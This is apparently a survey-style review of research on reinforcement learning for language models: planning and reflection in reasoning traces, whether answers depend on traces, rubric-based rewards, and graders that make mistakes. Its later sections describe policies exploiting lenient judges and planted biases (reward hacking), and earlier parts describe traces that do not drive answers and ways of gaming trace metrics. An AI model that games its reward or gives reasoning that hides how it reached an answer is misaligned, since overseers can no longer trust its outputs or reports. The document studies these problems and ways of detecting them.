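In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate planning from execution. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions, which included phrases like "let's try a different approach". They counted tokens in these phrases as planning and all others as execution.

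Researchers describe two overlapping phases of training in eight language and vision-language models. First, the model's uncertainty over execution tokens drops sharply, which suggests that it is learning to calculate and format reliably. Later, its planning phrases become more varied as accuracy and response length increase. The first phase was short or absent in models that were already strong. The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort failed rollouts by cause and found that strategy errors decreased more than other errors.

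The order makes sense, because a good plan earns no reward if an arithmetic mistake makes the answer wrong. But a wider range of planning phrases may not mean that the plans vary more, since a model can write that it will try a different approach and then repeat the old one.

Wang and colleagues used the distinction for credit assignment in a method called HICRA. For planning tokens only, it replaces the advantage A with

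$$A+0.2\,|A|$$

HICRA raises the advantage of planning tokens in both correct and wrong rollouts. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, planning tokens get +0.90 instead of +0.75 in correct rollouts, and −0.20 instead of −0.25 in wrong ones. Over the group, these add up to +0.60 instead of zero, so HICRA makes planning phrases more common even if they have nothing to do with success. More planning language after HICRA is therefore not evidence that planning helped.

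The accuracy results are better evidence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 73.1% on the 2024 AIME when trained with HICRA, compared with 68.5% with GRPO. On the 2025 exam, it scored 65.1% with HICRA and 60.0% with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better with HICRA than with GRPO on four of six tests and slightly worse on the other two.

### How often reflection corrects an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They used a language model to mark every point where a trace reached a possible answer, and counted all text after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

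These figures do not cover mistakes that a model catches before its first answer, which may be where most useful self-correction happens. They also do not cover agents that recover from errors using feedback from their environment. Kang and colleagues found that stopping early saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, which is a small loss overall but about as large as the whole benefit of reflection.

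To test how reflection in training examples affects accuracy, Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned models on equal amounts of text from each version. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the versions with the most reflection than on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the model several ways to solve the same problem.

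d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy partway through a trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and examined more than a million traces from mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o found a change of strategy in 6.3% of them. For the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time, and those without were right 16.4% of the time.

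Much of that gap comes from the puzzles, where changes were most common and the model almost never succeeded. On mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% when the model changed strategy and 32.7% when it did not. Controlling for the problem reduces the difference to about 8 percentage points. Even this does not show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may change strategy mainly when an attempt is already going badly. On nearly half of the questions that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined, R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

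Changes of strategy did not become more common or more useful as training went on. However, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, so the result may not apply to models with much more training. Prompting had a larger effect. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again and told it to reconsider, its average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong.

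### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace can be clear and correct without having any effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how far an answer depends on the trace and whether the trace is enough to reach it. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts off a trace of T tokens after each token k and makes the model answer at once:

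$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero if they are equal. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.25 for the first half of the trace and 1 for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

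For the second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. A low score indicates that the trace is too vague to follow without the question, but a high score does not guarantee that every step is present.

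Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, such as small logic puzzles and matrix operations, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace short made little difference to the answer. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle replaced its reasoning with "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt.

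The researchers then trained models to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the models trained with reasoning. Where either measure had stayed high, the models trained with reasoning did better by 18 points. This supports the interpretation that the model had learned to solve some tasks without using its trace.

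Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest MATH level, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards can therefore lead to useful traces when the task requires written steps, but they do not guarantee them.

Fine-tuning on a few good examples first can change the result. Yu and colleagues did this with traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, on eight tasks where both CIR and SR had ended near zero. With 64 examples per task, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Final accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

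The researchers also added CIR or SR directly to the outcome reward. Rewarding either generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, but their language was less varied. A policy could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes such copies, and the improvement remained.

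CIR also has a weakness, because it depends on when the answer becomes clear. In the earlier example, moving the jump in probability from halfway to 90% of the way through the trace raises CIR from 0.27 to 0.49. A policy could therefore earn more reward by starting with filler and leaving the decisive calculation until the end.

### Traces as evidence of how a model reached its answer

Internal measurements also suggest that the role of the trace depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before another model could infer it from the trace. For one history question, the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but R1 went through all four options three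 times. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions and the other model's improved at about the same rate.

Later reasoning can change the answer even after a probe has confidently predicted one. On a question about Python, the probe was 90% confident in one option until R1's trace mentioned that the question specified Python 3. The trace and the probe then switched to another answer. Boppana and colleagues also found that reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking were about twice as frequent per step in traces where the probe was not highly confident throughout. Expressions of doubt therefore carry some information about uncertainty, but the researchers found no consistent link between their timing and changes in the probe's prediction.

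Kou and colleagues tested such expressions more directly by inserting arithmetic errors into correct partial solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences of an error from 47.1% to 73.7%. The rate after error-free passages also rose, from 19.9% to 25.4%. If one passage in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error. A model can therefore be fairly good at detecting errors even if most of its rechecks confirm what it had already written.

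Automatic counts of these behaviors are less reliable than they seem. In a sample of 60 sentences, human experts found that the share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning. The results from one language model judge showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, although those from a second largely matched the experts' findings. Studies that use a single model judge to track reflection or planning during training need human checks at more than one stage.

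A trace shows which intermediate results the model wrote down, and a reader can check whether they are correct and lead to the answer. It may also contain something a monitor should know, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested. But the model may not have relied on the argument in the trace, even if that argument is sound, and factors the trace omits may have affected the answer. Researchers can get stronger evidence by cutting or altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes, though this tests only the written part of the model's reasoning.

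## Experiments that train on rubrics

Most of the training experiments described so far rewarded a final answer that a program could check. With rubric rewards, a language model applies the criteria during training, and often a second language model, or even the same one, grades the finished model. How much we can conclude from these experiments therefore depends on how independent the final test was of the grader used in training.

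### Writing and applying the criteria

Human experts write the rubrics at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they did this for 1,000 training prompts, with 10 to 40 criteria each. The writer first reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants. If a user asks for help with their Spanish but fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish in the same prompt, a rubric that takes the request at face value will reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

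The writer then tests each criterion on a judge. They grade a sample answer by hand, check that the judge agrees, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips and check that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart", so the writer had to spell out what counts as alliteration in poetry. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on these rubrics raised the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts by 15.5 points. The model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside instruction-following tests that also use rubrics.

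It is cheaper to have a language model derive the rubric from a reference answer. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending the 150-milliequivalent dose), three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall.

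When the judge scored the criteria one by one, Gunjal and colleagues gave each essential criterion a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each pitfall 0.9. The weights for this question's criteria add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends the full 780 mEq and meets no other criterion, earns 1.7 / 5.3, or 32% of the reward. A judge that sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating can reject the answer for the overdose, but then nobody can trace how it weighed the criteria.

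Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, recommend querying the judge separately for each criterion, so that its assessment of one quality does not influence its verdict on another. Even with separate queries, judges can differ widely. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 criteria to reports from three AI research systems and agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with Claude as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini, a difference at least twice as large as the gap between the top two systems under either judge.

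The wording of a criterion affects how much the judge has to know. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for a question about why water expands when it freezes. One requires the answer to mention hydrogen bonding, which the judge can look for. The other requires a "scientifically accurate explanation", so the judge has to know the science. Judges agreed more on criteria of the first kind than on the second, with an average kappa of 0.72 versus 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second figure comes from only 59 verdicts.

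### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., ICLR 2026) tested the method in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Two comparison runs used the same model and judge but no rubric. In one, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and in the other, it compared the answer with the reference answer before rating it. A third comparison run used the same list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, for every prompt.

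The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating. Compared with training on simple ratings, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The advantage over ratings based on a reference answer was small. Fixed weights did somewhat worse than a single rating, and general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

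GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward and also graded the HealthBench answers, so any answers it accepted too easily would have raised both the reward and the test score. GPQA has fixed answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the trained model improved.

A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score (%) |
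|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Compared with using the judge's rating alone, a reference answer added 7.8 points, a rubric added 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12.0. The benefits of the reference answer and the rubric overlap because a good rubric mostly restates what the reference answer contains. Human-written rubrics did no better than model-written ones. Gunjal and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells training data, and this result doesn't help their employer sell expert-written rubrics.

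The experiment gives weaker evidence about which details of a rubric matter. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. But two runs with apparently the same settings scored 35.9% and 37.2%, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The benefit of rubrics for weak judges is clearer. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, adding rubrics raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points, nearly to the level reached with larger judges.

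### Criteria that separate good attempts from bad ones

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a criterion that every rollout meets or every rollout fails does not affect the direction of the update. Several later designs try to produce criteria on which the rollouts differ.

The simplest source of criteria is the prompt itself. Mehta and colleagues mention a 2025 method that extracts a checklist from each instruction. The method needs no reference answer, but the checklist can easily miss requirements the user left unstated.

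A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the policy learns to meet it. DR Tulu, an open research agent from 2025, therefore used rubrics that evolve during training. According to *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this method, the judge compares several rollouts for the same question and writes new criteria that capture how they differ. It drops criteria that no longer distinguish good rollouts from bad ones, except for some that are permanent. DR Tulu's average score on four tests of long research reports rose from 46.0 before reinforcement learning to 53.6 afterwards.

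Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, argue that problems with rubrics often come from the question. No rubric can list everything a good answer to "explain machine learning" might contain. Narrowing the question carelessly makes the rubric worse. In one example, a language model rewrote a vague question about safe testosterone levels to ask for the limit in a particular medical guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria in the resulting rubric.

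QUBRIC collects key points from the answers of four strong models, then builds a scenario in which one or two of those points are the correct answer. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a high test result, and 10 of its 13 criteria distinguished between the four answers. A language model writes the criteria by comparing a strong model's answer with the policy's and looking for what the policy left out. A filter then keeps only questions on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

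The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 such questions. Its score on the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a test of answer quality, rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Rubric training on the original questions lowered the score to 68.6. Without the key points the score was 73.6, and without the difficulty filter it was 69.7, so both seem to matter, although the gain might vary between runs.

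The model also improved by an average of 6.3 points on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that were unlike its training data. Claude Sonnet 4 graded two of these tests, whereas a Qwen model was the judge in training. Using a different judge makes this a better check, though an earlier Claude model was among the four that supplied the key points. The third test has exact answers and needs no judge, and the model's score on it rose from 64.5 to 68.8.

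Changing the judge matters because judges make different kinds of mistakes. In a sample of 100 human-checked verdicts, the Qwen judge wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 13. Their overall accuracy is similar, but the Qwen judge's leniency is the greater risk in training.

### Research before the rubric

A language model that writes a rubric from memory may leave out important facts. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent search for relevant facts and common mistakes before it writes the criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with rubrics from different sources. Rubrics that GPT-5 had researched raised the model's score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, from 69.9 to 73.7. The benchmarks' own rubrics raised it almost as much,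 to 73.2. The two sets of rubrics also differ in author and style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

Rubrics with 40 to 50 criteria worked best on research and search tasks, while those with 5 to 8 worked best on tests of expert knowledge and reasoning.

Mei and colleagues also let the policy research and write its own rubrics, train on them, then write new ones. Three rounds improved the 8-billion-weight model on several tests without help from a stronger model. They then deliberately extended training to five rounds with a 30-billion-weight model. Its score on research and search tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training failed completely in the fifth. The share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 had already jumped from 5% to 20% in the third round. The researchers suggest treating such a jump as a warning to stop, but they checked this rule on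 only two model sizes.

### A verifier or a judge for each criterion

Many tasks are partly verifiable. A question about a chart may have an exact numerical answer, but a judge has to grade the explanation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore choose the grader separately for each criterion. They developed their method, RLR³, at Huawei for models that process images and text.

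For a verifiable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model does not receive the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reading the response. For other criteria, a judge model scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model receives the image, because a model that had the image might work out the answer itself and give the response credit for something the response never stated.

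RLR³ also gives a response zero reward if it fails any essential criterion, so minor merits cannot make up for a serious failure. Under this rule, the answer that recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate would get zero instead of 32%.

Yu and colleagues tested their graders on deliberately faulty responses. On responses designed to fool them, the graders wrongly gave credit for 18.0% of the checks when the program did the comparison and 21.2% when it did not. On responses that never gave a final answer, the rates were 11.5% and 15.1%. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so testing only on those would have missed the difference.

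### Rubrics for agents

A rubric can give partial credit for a long task that an agent rarely completes. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), also from Surge AI, an agent handles customer support for a fictional seller of computer parts. The agent has 23 tools and a database of more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. The search tool returned its maximum of 10 results, which went back only to November 18, and the model treated them as the complete list.

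The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks with 16 rollouts each. An unnamed language model judged each final response, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. A harmful action earlier in the rollout would therefore lower the reward only if it affected the final response.

After one pass through the tasks, the model met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 held-out tasks, up from 25.4%. These tasks come from the same simulated company and have the same kind of rubric, so the researchers also used outside tests:

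| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, several tool calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| BFCL, simple tool calls | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The Toolathlon result is the strongest evidence of transfer. The benchmark's 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, and it checks the results of the agent's actions instead of having a judge grade them against a rubric. The model also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three attempts, up from 10.

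Mehta and colleagues believe that the environment's realism, variety and expert rubrics explain the transfer. Surge AI sells such environments. The experiment covers one model and does not test their explanation, and the researchers leave a comparison with simpler tasks or rubrics to future work. Training on any multi-step tool tasks might have produced some of the same gains.

*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which Scale AI used its own training data to train Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA on 3,000 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined the tool calls and their outputs, and the reward was the share of essential criteria that the rollout met. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tasks with many tools, the share of tasks scoring at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%, and the share scoring at least 0.50 rose from 15.8% to 31.9%.

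In a sample rollout, the agent had to compare billing complaint counts, find out when an employee last logged in, and calculate customer feedback rates. It found the login correctly, but then looked for the feedback data in a stock market tool and falsely reported a 100% drop in complaints. A rubric can still give this rollout credit for the login. Such partial successes matter because Dumitru and colleagues estimate that more than 85% of rollouts do not fully solve their task.

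After training, the agent repeated fewer calls and more often ended the task itself instead of reaching the step limit. But the experiment compared only the trained and untrained models, so it does not show how much the rubrics contributed. MCP Atlas also grades by rubric, and Scale built the training data specifically to improve results on it, so the experiment provides less evidence of general ability than CoreCraft's outside tests.

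### Separate grades for separate stages

Partial credit makes the grades within a group differ, but ordinary GRPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Li and colleagues, from Google and the University of Illinois, tried to improve this credit assignment in RubricEM. They trained an 8-billion-weight research agent to work in four marked stages: planning, research, review and answer. The judge writes criteria for each stage by comparing rollouts, then scores the stages separately. The return for stage k of rollout i is

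$$G_{i,k}=\sum_{j=k}^{4}\lambda_{k,j}\,R_{i,j}$$

where R_{i,j} is the score of stage j, and λ_{k,j} sets how much a later stage counts towards an earlier one. A stage's own score has a weight of 1. GRPO then compares the returns for each stage across the group.

Suppose rollout A scores 0.9 for its plan and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 for the three later stages, while rollout B scores 0.5 for its plan and 0.8 for each later stage. If each later score is weighted by a quarter, A's plan has a return of 0.9 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 1.25, and B's has 0.5 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 1.10. Training then favors A's plan and B's answer. If only the final answer were graded, training would favor every stage of B.

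RubricEM also trains the model to write lessons from its finished rollouts, and later attempts can use them. The judge scores how useful these lessons are.

The finished RubricEM agent averaged 55.5 on the four tests of research reports, compared with 53.6 for DR Tulu. RubricEM was already 3.2 points ahead before reinforcement learning, then gained 6.3 points while DR Tulu gained 7.6, so its final lead is not evidence of better reinforcement learning. In a fairer comparison, four runs started from the same model and trained for 600 steps each. The stage grades and the lessons each improved the average over DR Tulu's method, and using both improved it most. Each of these scores comes from only 100 questions per test.

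All four tests use graders to assess open-ended reports, so Li and colleagues also tested the agent on questions with short factual answers. Its average score rose from 67.8 to 73.5, although the reinforcement learning had used only questions that require long reports. On DeepSearchQA, the hardest of the short-answer tests, the score rose from 37.0 to 53.0. Better search is a more likely explanation for these gains than a writing style that graders score highly.

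### Mixing rubric and verifiable rewards

DeepSeek and Moonshot train on both verifiable and rubric rewards, but their reports do not isolate the benefit of combining them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes an experiment that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. Training on both kinds of reward worked better than training on either alone.

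RLR³ mixes them within a single task. Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model on each of three sets of image questions, once with a reward for the final answer only and once with their rubrics. The average score over 15 benchmarks was higher with the rubrics for all three sets, at 77.7 versus 76.4, 78.1 versus 76.4, and 78.2 versus 77.4. Most of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the gains do not depend mainly on a judge's opinion. But for every run, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so differences of about a point are uncertain. The method also changed how it scaled and combined the scores, so the additional criteria may not explain the whole gain.

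Zhang and colleagues' results suggest why a mixture could help. Training on format rules that a program can check raised their model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such rules, from 84.0 to 89.4, but lowered its ArenaHard score from 71.0 to 63.8. QUBRIC raised the ArenaHard score and lowered the IFEval score by 1.7 points. Each reward mostly improved what it measured and lowered the other score, but no run in this comparison combined the two rewards.

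The evidence therefore supports adding rubrics to verifiable rewards, but it does not show which proportions work best or how to combine the scores. One option is to give no reward if a response fails any essential criterion, as RLR³ does. But on long agent tasks, this would remove most of the partial credit that Dumitru and colleagues relied on, and many groups would again have no successful rollout to learn from.

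## Experiments with graders that make mistakes

A policy trained on rubrics can raise its reward without giving better answers if the judge gives credit for criteria that the answers don't meet. This can also happen when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something that matters, such as whether the rest of the answer is true. A better judge can fix the first problem but not the second. To detect judge errors, researchers regrade the same answers with the same rubric and better judges. To detect omissions, they compare which answers the same judges choose with and without the rubric.

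### Training against a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

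Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

The main measure is the exploitation rate. Among criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier, it is the share of total weight that all three panel members reject. If these newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 4, the rate is 40%. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies with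 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in a similar way. Their rates in medicine started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The panel also makes mistakes. On about 3,200 medical verdicts, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 for agreement with human experts (macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight). GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3. The weak judge was only about four points behind on these ordinary answers, which other models had written, but the gap grew much larger once a policy had trained against it.

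HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the judge, provides a partly independent check. The untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was at 31.6% at step 450. The weak-judge policy still finished 6.3 points above the untrained model, so it had both improved and learned to exploit its judge.

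### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require at least three items with an explanation of each, and the judge passes an answer that lists several items without explaining them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In one such case, it passed a recommendation that lacked the required explanation of why it was necessary.

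In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched the answer to the criterion too loosely. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge that checks only the topic might pass an answer that mentions changes in the blood during pregnancy.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which changed little during training. This suggests that the policy wrote more and more of the kind of text that judges already tend to pass too easily, rather than discovering one special trick.

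### A warning signal from the policy's probabilities

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer o with and without the rubric in the prompt:

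$$\Delta=\mathrm{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without, Δ is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, Δ rises towards zero.

The answers written with the rubric are hard to match. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the medical rubrics, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without them.

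Across the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, both peaked partway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use Δ rather than the training reward to decide when to stop training.

Δ is less useful for detecting omissions in the rubric, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that same rubric. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving until near the end of training, but the resulting medical answers did badly when judges compared them without the rubric.

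### When the rubric leaves something out

The panel compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the finished medical policy that had trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
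|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely cause is that rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content, down from 51.6%. The share met rose most for criteria asking for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

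Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. Longer answers contained more claims, so there were more chances for error. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining the policy on rubrics with more penalties.

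The instructions to the judges probably made the difference look larger. When scoring without the rubric, the judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the judges preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. There is fairly strong evidence that these rubrics reward completeness at the expense of accuracy and brevity, but it is uncertain how much worse human readers would find the answers.

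### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL with a bias they had planted themselves. One judge grades the answer against a rubric. A second checks only for a chosen feature and adds a bonus:

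$$r=r_{\text{rubric}}+0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. Because the environment records the two parts separately, researchers can see the rubric score stall or fall while the total reward keeps rising.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one of four biases in each run. The second judge rewarded particular words, a warm tone with blessings or friendly closings, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

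| Training tasks | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. If a feature appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of other answers, its odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers.

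In both sets of tasks, policies found biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training reinforces whole answers, so a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common along with them, while the rubric score discourages a feature that appears mainly in bad answers. The pattern does not hold across all six runs, since the bias with the highest ratio came third. The odds ratio also does not measure how common a feature is, which matters because a policy can only be rewarded for features it already produces.

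The researchers attribute the lack of exploitation in two runs to rarity. One run combined the warm tone with VerInstruct, and the other combined the three-part format with HealthBench. Longer training might still have led to exploitation.

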